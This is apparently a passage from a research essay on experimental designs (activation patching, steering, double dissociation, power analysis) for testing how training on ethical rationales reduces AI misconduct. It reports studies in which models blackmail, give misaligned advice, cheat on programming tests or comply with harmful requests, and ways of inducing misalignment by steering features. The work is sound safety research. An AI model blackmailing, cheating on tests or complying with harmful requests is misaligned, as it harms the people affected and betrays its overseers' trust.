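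Conventions and dispositions therefore depended mostly on how the model processed the prompt, while abilities depended on using the changed weights to generate the reply. For example, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply.

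Both halves of this split are effects of the weight change, and no model had written a trace. But the token positions where patching had the most effect offer a way to distinguish a settled disposition from latent reasoning. Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured how closely the patched model's word probabilities resembled those of each original model. In Qwen2.5, much of the shift for several behaviours came from patching the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. Activations there can't contain reasoning about a message the network hasn't processed yet. That part of the change looks like a settled disposition, although the starting model could still reason about the message under the influence of that disposition.

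For the dispositions, a large further shift came at the last token of the prompt, by which point the network has read the whole prompt, so this shift could come from either source. An experimenter could apply the same test to a model trained on rationales. If patching only the tokens before the emails removed the benefit of rationales, the benefit would not depend entirely on working through those emails.

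Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the token positions where patching has the most effect also vary with how widely a behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned models under different system prompts to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins or cheating on programming tests. They then patched each fine-tuned model by replacing its activations with its starting model's, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Patching the system prompt removed more of the behaviour when it stayed confined to the training prompt, while patching the opening tokens removed more when it spread to other prompts. This is a correlation across models, but it suggests that experimenters could use patching to predict whether a disposition learned from rationales will extend beyond the training scenarios.

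### Patching single layers and attention heads

Other studies divide the network by component instead of by position. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time. Chaudhury then measured, over 80 pairs of responses, how much more probability the model assigned to the response people had preferred than to the one they had rejected. The middle layers had the largest effect. Chaudhury also patched in the reverse direction, scaled the patch up and down, and tried random activations, all useful controls for any such study.

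The evidence that alignment is localized in one layer is weaker. A regression identified only layer 8, but its coefficient was negative, so larger changes in that layer's activations were associated with smaller gains. The study also covers only one pair of small models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested how interventions affect what models write. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they found the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched 368 attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the starting model, one at a time, and chose the five that moved its activations furthest towards misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all three copies.

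Finally, they replaced those five heads' outputs with the starting model's while each fine-tuned model wrote freely. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | No patch | Five selected heads | Five random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

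The comparison with random heads makes this much stronger evidence than the fall alone, because it shows that disturbing five arbitrary heads is not enough to cause the fall. The answers also stayed coherent. But each rate comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt, and from one training run.

Even a clean result doesn't show that training changed the weights of those five heads, because a head's output also depends on the activations it receives. The output may differ because training altered an earlier layer. Haseeb and Tahir note that their method doesn't isolate the responsible weight updates. Finding those would require removing the weight change from the five heads while keeping it in the rest of the model, and then keeping it only in the five heads.

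### Adding and removing a learned direction

Training can also change how strongly a model represents a general trait. Researchers look for a *direction*, a pattern across many activations that grows stronger or weaker with the trait. If *h* is the list of activations at one position and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can add some of it or remove it:

steering: h′ = h + αv,

removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v.

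A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Removal deletes whatever amount of the direction is present.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes one way to find persona vectors, which are directions of this kind. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compare the activations in the two cases. They can use the same vectors to predict and control personality changes that come from fine-tuning.

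Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the original model along each one's direction. They limited incoherent answers to 10% to avoid counting nonsense as misconduct.

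This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest resembled a toxic character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made several fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning had also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring the most weakened one, which is associated with the ordinary assistant character, brought the misalignment score below 1%.

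*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on four open models. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B, one active on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant, raised its misalignment rate to 62%. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 lowered their misalignment rate to about 1%. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

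How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it controlled behaviour, so an experimenter can't identify the cause by comparing activations alone. Some features that were effective at causing misalignment did little to reduce it, so a direction can be enough to produce a behaviour even if a particular fine-tuned model doesn't use it.

These directions represent traits rather than reasons, so even if removing an "ethical assistant" direction abolished the benefit of rationales, the benefit could still come from a settled disposition that involves no reasoning. To test for latent reasoning, the experimenter has to remove representations of concepts such as coercion or privacy, and check that they become active only in scenarios where they are relevant. Anthropic's removal of ethics-related patterns from Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to this test, because the model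 had learned from written reflections but did not write any when it was evaluated. Applying the same removal to a model trained only on behaviour would show whether the dependence on these patterns came from the reflections.

### Damaging reasoning without damaging refusal

Another approach is to disable the parts of a network that support reasoning and see whether the model still behaves well. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each attention head to tell right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. It then set to zero the weights of the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose probes were most accurate.

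| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | Reasoning accuracy after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.42% | 23.83% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 48.69% | 33.41% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 51.30% | 32.79% | 97.00% | 98.20% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is shallow and doesn't depend on reasoning. The result does show that the models could keep refusing after losing much of their ability to answer common-sense questions. But even in the earliest layers, probes could separate the harmful requests from ordinary questions almost perfectly, so refusing them may only require recognising the topic. The blackmail decision, by contrast, requires a model to connect facts from several emails.

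The choice of heads is also questionable. Hu and colleagues describe probe results in detail for two models, and in both, probe accuracy on the reasoning task stayed near chance throughout the first 11 layers. The "best" heads in those layers may have been little better than a random selection, and removing many early heads could harm a difficult task more than an easy one. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers would test whether the selection mattered.

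The same study includes a pair of models better suited to the question. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on refusals alone and another on refusals preceded by written reasons. On a range of disguised harmful requests, the first gave harmful responses 26.0% of the time and the second 7.6%. They disabled heads in ready-made chat models, not in this pair. If the heads that support reasoning mattered only in the model trained with reasons, that would be evidence that its extra safety depends on reasoning, either written or latent.

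### Reasoning that makes models less safe

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, studied the effect of reasoning at the moment of decision separately from its effect in training. The first part kept the weights fixed. Turning thinking on made four Qwen3 models comply more often with harmful requests. In Qwen3-32B, the misconduct rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1%. Starting the trace with a sentence that committed the model to lazy reasoning, such as seeking simple confirmation, raised the misconduct rate by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models.

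They also examined the internals of Qwen3-4B with thinking off, when the prompt contains an empty thinking block. Some attention heads focused on that block as the model began its reply, and disabling them weakened the internal signal of refusal more than disabling random heads did. In suppression experiments, an empty block may therefore itself encourage refusal, so a model could behave well without its trace partly because of the formatting used to remove it.

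In the second part, Yan and colleagues changed the weights by fine-tuning eight models on maths problems. Training on longer solutions that another model had edited to include lazy reasoning raised misconduct by an average of 12.9 points in four models of standard design and 16.8 points in four *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. When the editing removed lazy reasoning instead, misconduct fell by 2.9 points in the standard models but rose by 6.4 points in the mixture-of-experts models. Training on similar maths text that only required the model to copy information had almost no effect.

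The kind of reasoning in training texts can therefore change how safe a model is, even when the texts have nothing to do with safety. The experiments don't show how this happens, but the first part of the study makes it plausible that the trained models wrote lazy traces during the test and followed them. A trace swap could test this.

To see what had changed inside the models, Yan and colleagues first identified neurons (individual units in the network) that were more active when a model refused. Setting them to zero raised misconduct by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2. They then measured two changes in activations after maths training: S, the shrinkage on harmful requests, and M, the growth on maths problems. Their score combines them as

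score = 2SM / (S + M),

which is high only if both changes are large. Across training checkpoints of four models, this score had an average correlation of 0.65 with the change in misconduct when they calculated it on the safety neurons, and 0.06 on random ones. That supports their view that safety and maths compete for the same neurons, but a correlation can't show that the competition caused the misconduct. It also varied widely between models, from 0.30 to 0.89.

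### How an intervention can mislead

Zeroing the safety neurons also lowered maths accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for zeroing random neurons. This is evidence that safety and maths use some of the same neurons, but it also shows how easily an intervention can damage general ability. As with suppression, the experimenter should check that the model still understands the scenario, and should also test it on unrelated tasks.

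Broken output can also be mistaken for a specific effect of the intervention. When Loos and Eberle replaced a fine-tuned model's whole cache in the sentence-parsing task, between 17% and 41% of its answers collapsed into repetition. If they had counted only correct answers, these failures would have looked like evidence that the model had stored its ability in the cache.

Some interventions also create activations that the network would never produce on its own. Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, and steering can push a feature far beyond its ordinary range. Steering the Gemma 3 feature, for example, produced 62% misalignment, while fine-tuning that model on bad advice had produced at most 35%. Replacing activations with those of a closely related model on the same text usually disturbs the network less, but the resulting mixture may still be one that neither model would produce.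 Trying several strengths helps, because an effect that appears only at extreme strengths is poor evidence about ordinary behaviour.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error, where removing something important appears to have no effect. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German at different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The fine-tuned model's cache made the starting model answer in German at least 78% of the time at every rate. The results of the reverse test depended on the rate.

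| Learning rate | German answers when the fine-tuned model used the starting model's cache |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | None |
| 0.0001 | 64% |
| 0.0002 | 86% |

At the higher rates, the model could produce German either from its reading of the prompt or from its changed weights during writing. An experimenter who tested only whether the cache was necessary would have wrongly concluded that the cache hardly mattered. The same mistake is possible with a rationale-trained model if it can decline blackmail either by reading its trace or through a disposition in its weights. Patching in both directions guards against this mistake, as does disabling the two pathways separately and then together.

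### From a located effect to the training text

None of these methods shows which training text caused an effect. To test directly whether certain text causes misalignment, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from the same content did.

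The form of the text, or the style of the model that wrote it, therefore mattered as well as the subject. Stories about villains activate a villain feature, but those stories may not have strengthened it in training. Similarly, a coercion feature that responds to ethical rationales could have grown stronger because of the good actions beside them rather than the rationales themselves.

Other methods trace behaviour to training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) predicts which training examples promote a trait by combining persona vectors with estimates of how individual examples changed the model. These predictions can narrow the search, but retraining without the suspected text is a more direct test.

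A test of rationales should apply each patch to every arm of the training experiment. Suppose removing a direction raises misconduct by 20 points in the rationale-trained model. If removing it raises misconduct just as much in models trained on neutral text or on reasons from another scenario, the effect does not depend on reasons that fit the case. If the rise appears only in the rationale-trained model, and across several training seeds, the reasons are the most likely cause.

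## What would count as a double dissociation

If a rationale-trained model behaves worse after reading the behaviour-only model's trace, the trace probably mattered, but the swap may also have been a crude intervention, or any disturbance might have spoiled the behaviour. A *double dissociation* would be harder to explain in these ways. One behaviour would get worse when the experimenter changed the trace but not when they undid the weight change, and another would get worse when they undid the weight change but not when they changed the trace. Neuropsychologists use this term, and they have argued since the 1950s about what the pattern proves.

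### The argument from brain injury

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can impair people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. As Davies (2010) describes in *Double Dissociation*, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955 that both senses might still depend on these lobes, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Better evidence that the lobes serve vision and not touch would come from a patient with damage elsewhere in the brain who had lost the ability to tell things apart by touch but kept it by sight.

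The memory patients HM and KF show what the second case adds. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could repeat back six digits but could not form long-term memories of new events. This fits a simple chain in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The chain can't easily explain KF, because information was reaching his long-term memory without a working short-term store.

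When Hu and colleagues disabled attention heads, accuracy on common-sense questions fell, but the model still refused harmful requests. This is a single dissociation, and it may have occurred simply because refusal is the easier task. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that damages refusal and spares common-sense reasoning.

Even two opposite dissociations can be misleading, for example when two patients have different amounts of damage to the same system. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice described this *resource artefact* in 1988. The figures below are invented.

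| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| One system, mild damage | 90% | 70% |
| One system, severe damage | 20% | 40% |
| Crossed pattern, patient A | 90% | 30% |
| Crossed pattern, patient B | 30% | 90% |

A single system can explain the first two rows, although they look like a double dissociation because one patient is better at task I and the other at task II. The mildly damaged patient does better than the other on both tasks. Performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. Shallice therefore compares the patients on the same task and requires each patient to beat the other on one of the two tasks, as in the last two rows. A single system can't produce that pattern if damage never improves its performance.

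He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend the same logic for artificial networks, where experimenters can choose exactly what to damage. They also warn that a network may repair itself after an intervention, which would make a damaged part look unimportant.

### Single systems that produce a crossed pattern

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) objected to inferring separate processes from a double dissociation because a single process can produce the same pattern. They also objected that the inference assumes each variable affects only its intended process, an assumption few psychologists believe.

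David Plaut gave an example in 1995, using a small network that read words aloud. Removing 20% of the connections that carried information forward mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections that refined a word's meaning through feedback impaired its reading of concrete words more. Yet every connection took part in reading both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning in the network, so they benefited more from the feedback.

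Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections did different jobs, whatever they are called. Bullinaria had earlier argued that networks without such a division produce only single dissociations, provided they are large enough that no individual unit acts as a module. Later simulations weakened that claim by producing a crossed pattern in a network with no division of labour, after Bullinaria balanced how regular the items were against how often they appeared in training. The direction of the dissociation also reversed as the damage increased, so testing only one strength of an intervention can badly mislead an experimenter.

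Crossed patterns can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes some of them to the tails of a bell curve, since a few copies of a network will show opposite deficits if enough copies are damaged at random. Davies describes a later study of this kind in which Kim Plunkett and a colleague took a network that had learned plurals and past tenses and made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By the strictest definition, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Anyone who published that copy alongside one of the 126 would be reporting a double dissociation from a single mechanism.

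Davies answers that no evidence in science guarantees its own explanation, and that a double dissociation only has to shift the balance between theories. In symbols, with DD for the double dissociation,

Bayes' rule gives the odds, after a double dissociation (DD), that rationales act through two routes (changing the model's weights and guiding its individual decisions) rather than one: P(two routes | DD) / P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) / P(DD | one route)] · [P(two routes) / P(one route)]. The first ratio on the right is how many times more probable a double dissociation is if there are two routes than if there is one, and the second is the odds before the result was observed.

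Two damaged copies drawn at random from that study would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. If two-route networks produced the pattern more often, finding it would be evidence for two routes, but much weaker evidence if the experimenter had searched thousands of copies for a suitable pair.

These objections apply unevenly to language models. An experimenter can manipulate both a model's weights and its written trace, so no double dissociation is needed to prove that they exist. The open question is how much each behaviour depends on each of them. As in Plaut's network, two behaviours may both use both routes, in different proportions. The objection from chance still applies fully, because training seeds vary at random and an experimenter could search many behaviours for a pair whose results cross.

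### Plotting one behaviour against the other

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a different test, which is a special case of *state-trace analysis*. In this method, each experimental condition is one point on a graph, with the rate of one behaviour on the horizontal axis and the rate of the other on the vertical axis. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single quantity, such as a model's general caution, determines both rates, changing it can only move the points along one line. If the two rates rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others, no single rising or falling line fits, so at least two quantities must affect them. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a *reversed association*.

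This test doesn't assume that a misconduct rate measures the underlying quantity in equal steps. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations depend on such an assumption and disappear under state-trace analysis.

The test assumes that each rate moves in only one direction as the underlying quantity grows. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* points out that a bent line could mean this assumption is false. For example, more caution might reduce blackmail up to a point, then make a model so worried about its mission that it blackmails more.

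Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, argues that an experiment needs at least two measures, because with only one, even a crossed interaction between two factors is compatible with a single process. Henson adds that when the parts of a network feed into each other, a reversed association shows that the network contains more than one process, but not where those processes are.

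### A crossed example with misconduct rates

For a language model, the experimenter starts with the rationale-trained model acting after it reads its own trace, then replaces only the trace or only the weights. In a *trace substitution*, the rationale-trained model reads the behaviour-only model's trace before acting. In a *weight substitution*, the behaviour-only model reads the rationale-trained model's trace before acting. The misconduct rates in this table are invented.

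| Combination | Acting model | Trace | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, R0) | Behaviour-only | Its own | 40% | 40% |
| Y(1, R1) | Rationale-trained | Its own | 5% | 5% |
| Y(1, R0) | Rationale-trained | Behaviour-only model's | 7% | 37% |
| Y(0, R1) | Behaviour-only | Rationale-trained model's | 38% | 8% |

Training on rationales reduces both behaviours by 35 points, so the usual comparison between the two models would show no difference between them.

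For behaviour A, substituting the trace raises misconduct only from 5% to 7%, while substituting the weights returns it nearly to its original level. The direct effect is −33 points and the indirect effect is −2, which suggests weight-level shaping. For behaviour B, substituting the weights preserves nearly all of the benefit, but substituting the trace returns misconduct to 37%. The direct effect is −3 points and the indirect effect is −32, which suggests per-decision mediation. The interaction is zero for both behaviours, so these figures don't depend on the order of calculation.

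A difference in difficulty between the behaviours can't produce this table. If behaviour B were more fragile, the weight substitution would also disrupt it more than A, but it disrupts B much less. A difference in strength between the substitutions can't produce the table either, because each disrupts one of the behaviours more than the other substitution does.

The results in the table also pass the state-trace test. Between the two models in ordinary use, both rates rise from 5% to 40%. Between the trace substitution and the weight substitution, A rises from 7% to 38% while B falls from 37% to 8%, so no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all four points.

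Some real mechanisms would never produce a double dissociation, including those where good behaviour needs both the changed weights and the trace, or where either alone is enough. Failing to find one is therefore poor evidence that only one route exists.

The experimenter can compare two training regimes instead of two behaviours. One model learns to decline blackmail from examples that give the reasons before the action, and another learns from the same examples with the reasons after it. The benefit of the reasons should depend mainly on the trace in the first model and mainly on the weights in the second. This design keeps the difficulty of the task constant, but both models must write a trace at test time so that the experimenter can substitute another. Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling rationales hurt performance when they came before the answer and hardly mattered when they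 came after it. This is only a partial precedent, because their shuffling changed both the training text and the text written at test time.

### What latent reasoning leaves open

The 33-point direct effect for behaviour A could still come from either a settled disposition or latent reasoning. To separate them, the experimenter needs a third intervention, which is to remove the activations for the learned reasons while the rationale-trained model acts without writing a reasoning trace. For comparison, the experimenter also removes random activations of the same size. If misconduct rises from 7% to 30% only when the activations for the learned reasons are removed, latent reasoning is the better explanation. If it stays near 7%, that is weak evidence for a settled disposition, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong activations.

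That risk is considerable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested addition, where the hidden quantity, the digit carried from one column to the next, is known exactly. A simple classifier could read the carry from the activations, but in 64 attempts, replacing the activations at the chosen layer and positions never produced the answer that a changed carry should give. Ethical reasons are much harder to locate in a model's activations than carried digits.

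Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, treated internal activity as the mediator in a four-cell design. They studied three models with a switch for thinking, whose scores on competition maths improved after further training with thinking off. To see why, they found the average difference between each original model's activations with thinking on and off, and measured how far training had moved the model in that direction. They then pushed each original model along that direction and pushed each trained model back.

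Pushing the original model forward, at the best of five strengths, reproduced 92% to 110% of the largest gain from training. Pushing nine improved models back showed that 42% to 79% of their gains depended on the shift. The same procedure improved two other models that had got worse and moved away from thinking during training, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

Much of a model's improvement with thinking off can therefore still come from something like thinking. Some of this was visible rather than latent, because words typical of deliberation became more common in the replies. For behaviour A, the experimenter would need to check the replies for such deliberation before calling the direct effect a disposition.

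### What each design can establish

| Design | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparison alone | Adding rationales changes behaviour, if the arms match | Which route produced the change |
| Rationales after the answer | Changes to the weights can improve a decision without written reasons | Whether written reasons matter when the model has them, or whether it reasons silently |
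| Suppression | Whether the benefit survives without a trace | Whether a lost benefit came from the reasons, the extra computation or the familiar format |
| Trace swap in both directions | How much of the benefit depends on the trace, for one behaviour | Whether the argument or a stated decision had the effect, or whether other behaviours work the same way |
| Activation patching | Which internal activations affect the action | Whether the rationales created that dependence, unless the experimenter patches every arm |
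| Combined crossed design | Whether two behaviours depend on the two routes in opposite ways | Where in the network either route lies, or what a third behaviour would show |

Once the models exist, the crossed design takes little more work than a good trace swap, since it applies the same four combinations to a second behaviour. The activation test adds most of the extra work. Without it, the design can separate the effect of the written trace from other influences but can't tell those influences apart.

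### The closest existing studies

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied both substitutions to two behaviours in models trained with and without rationales.

Dalton's addition experiments are the closest to the swaps. They used three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning. Each version answered after reading traces written by the others. Traces from the last version raised accuracy in all three, and all three did about equally well when given the same trace. Training had apparently improved the traces the model wrote more than its ability to use them.

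This resembles behaviour B, but a completed addition trace usually already contains the sum, so the models may only have copied it. The experiment also had no second behaviour and no version trained without reasoning.

Blocking attention to statements about carrying changed later predictions more in Dalton's last two versions than in the first, but only the reinforcement-learning version wrote traces that raised accuracy. A model can therefore depend on a trace without benefiting from it, so an experimenter should measure misconduct itself instead of general sensitivity to the text.

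*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) claims a double dissociation inside a language model. One set of activations controlled the value the model reported, and a different set controlled the value it used in further reasoning. This is evidence that double dissociations occur in language models, but the study did not compare training methods.

Two other findings look like opposite halves of a double dissociation. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 logic problems with seven steps. The reasoning was correct in all 31 cases where the model's answer was wrong. Puduppully and colleagues saw the reverse in their small maths models. On problems with 23 operations, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. Good traces and good answers can therefore each occur without the other. But the two studies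 used different tasks, and both graded traces that the models wrote naturally, so neither shows what would have happened with another trace or other weights.

### A complete study

The study needs at least four arms, all built from the same starting model: behaviour-only, rationale-trained, neutral text of equal length, and rationales from the wrong scenario. The behaviour-only arm must still write traces.

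Each model then acts under these conditions:

1. its own trace, written normally;
2. its own trace, saved and reinserted;
3. the other model's trace;
4. the other model's trace, reworded and with the decision removed;
5. a factual summary of the same length;
6. no trace;
7. no trace, with the activations for the learned reasons removed, and again with random activations removed.

The experimenter should choose the two behaviours before training the final models, and write down which route each is likely to use. Behaviour A could be refusing to give a stranger someone's medical records, where the problem is clear from the request itself. Behaviour B could be refusing a routine instruction that would hurt someone, where the model can discover the harm only by connecting facts from several emails. These are guesses, and a pilot study on separate models can test them. If the experimenter tried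 forty behaviours and reported the two that differed most, chance could produce a double dissociation, as it did in the randomly damaged networks.

Behaviour B also needs more computation than A, which could explain why it depends on a trace. The factual summary helps test this, because if it restores good behaviour, the model needed the facts in the trace and not the reasons.

The two substitutions should be similarly severe. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this. The researchers set parts of five small models' weights to zero and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention weights produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs, and damage to the other main component of each layer did so in 59.4%. The kinds of symptom differed even when the researchers matched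 the model, the layer and the amount of damage, so severity alone did not explain the difference. A study of rationales could similarly measure how much each substitution lowers performance on unrelated questions.

The procedure needs testing on models for which we already know whether rationales changed the weights or guide individual decisions. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) takes this approach to a different question about language models, fixing the measurements in advance and calibrating its verdicts on systems whose computation is already known. Here, the experimenter could train one model to behave well only when its trace contains an arbitrary code word, and another with traces unrelated to its actions. The procedure should detect mediation in the first model and shaping in the second.

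One workable rule is to count a behaviour as spared if the evidence rules out a rise in misconduct of 10 points or more. A statistically non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment could then make almost any behaviour look spared. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray argue in *Wanted* that definitions of a dissociation should rest on statistical tests instead of descriptions of the scores.

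| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A suffers more from the weight substitution, B suffers more from the trace substitution, and each is spared by the other substitution | Double dissociation |
| The same crossing, but a behaviour is not spared | Both routes matter, in different proportions |
| Only one behaviour shows a clear difference | Single dissociation, which difficulty might explain |
| Either substitution removes the benefit for both behaviours | The benefit needs the weights and the trace together |
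| Neither substitution removes the benefit for either behaviour | The weights or the trace alone may be enough |
| The method misjudges the models whose route is known | No conclusion |

### How many prompts and training runs

In Anthropic's experiments, misconduct was 15% after training on declined temptations and about 3% when the responses contained more ethical reasoning. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number of independent prompts per arm is

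n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 · (0.1275 + 0.0291) / 0.0144 ≈ 85.

A common refinement uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold and gives 89 prompts per arm. The experiment therefore needs at least roughly 90 prompts per arm, or about 105 with a stricter test for small counts. With 90, the experimenter should expect about 14 incidents in one arm and 3 in the other.

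The word "independent" is important. Experimenters often write a few scenarios and vary the names and details, and a model that blackmails in one version will probably do so in the others. With *m* versions of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of runs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the experimenter needs about 330 runs per arm, from 33 different scenarios. Ninety runs from nine scenarios would be worth only about 24 independent runs. Repeated sampling of one prompt has the same problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) analyses 45,000 replies, which is plenty for measuring what happens on its 50 questions, but any generalisation to other questions rests on a sample of only 50.

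In the crossed example, detecting the difference between 7% and 38%, or between 37% and 8%, takes fewer than 30 independent prompts per cell. Showing that a behaviour was spared takes more prompts. Excluding a 10-point rise takes about 110 per cell if the true rise is 2 points, from 5% to 7%, and about 150 if it is 3 points. These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. Around 150 different scenarios for each behaviour would therefore be a sensible target.

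The unit of replication is the training seed, because the claim is about what training on rationales does in general. Testing two models on thousands of prompts would give precise results for those two models only. The experimenter should therefore train each arm with several seeds, pair the models, and calculate one score per pair for each behaviour. For behaviour A, the score is the misconduct rate under the weight substitution minus the rate under the trace substitution, which is 38 − 7 = 31 points in the example. For behaviour B, the subtraction is reversed, which gives 37 − 8 = 29 points.

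Suppose these scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table gives the resulting uncertainty in the average.

| Training seeds per arm | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±37 points |
| 5 | ±19 points |
| 10 | ±11 points |

Three seeds would not be enough to establish even a 31-point difference, but five would. The variation between seeds could be larger than this assumes, as it was among Dubiński and colleagues' copies of GPT-4.1, so a pilot study should measure it first.

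### Floors and scales

A behaviour can appear spared because rationales had little room to improve it. If the behaviour-only model misbehaves in 4% of runs, rationales can improve its behaviour by at most 4 points, and no substitution can remove more than that improvement. Both behaviours would then appear spared under a 10-point rule. Similarly, Rao and colleagues left o3-mini out of a test of a prompting method because it already scored 100%, so the test could not have shown a benefit.

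Current models often start with misconduct rates near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.7%. An experimenter can use harder scenarios or a less thoroughly trained starting model to reach a misconduct rate of perhaps 30% to 60% in the behaviour-only arm. The rate should be similar for both behaviours, so that each has room to improve and to get worse.

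Whether two effects differ can also depend on the scale used to compare them. Suppose a trace substitution raises misconduct from 5% to 10% for one behaviour and from 20% to 40% for another. The second increase is four times as large in percentage points, but proportionally the two are equal, since both rates double. The odds, which statisticians often use to compare rates, rise by a factor of 2.1 for the first behaviour and 2.7 for the second. Researchers who chose the scale after seeing these data could therefore report a dissociation or report none.

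The crossing in the worked example doesn't have this weakness. For behaviour A, 38% is more than 7%, and for behaviour B, 8% is less than 37%, on any scale that preserves the order of the rates. The claims that a behaviour was spared are less secure because they depend on the scale. A rise from 5% to 7% is only 2 points, which is within the 10-point rule, but it is also a 40% increase in the number of incidents. The experimenter therefore has to choose both the scale and the threshold for the rule before seeing the results.
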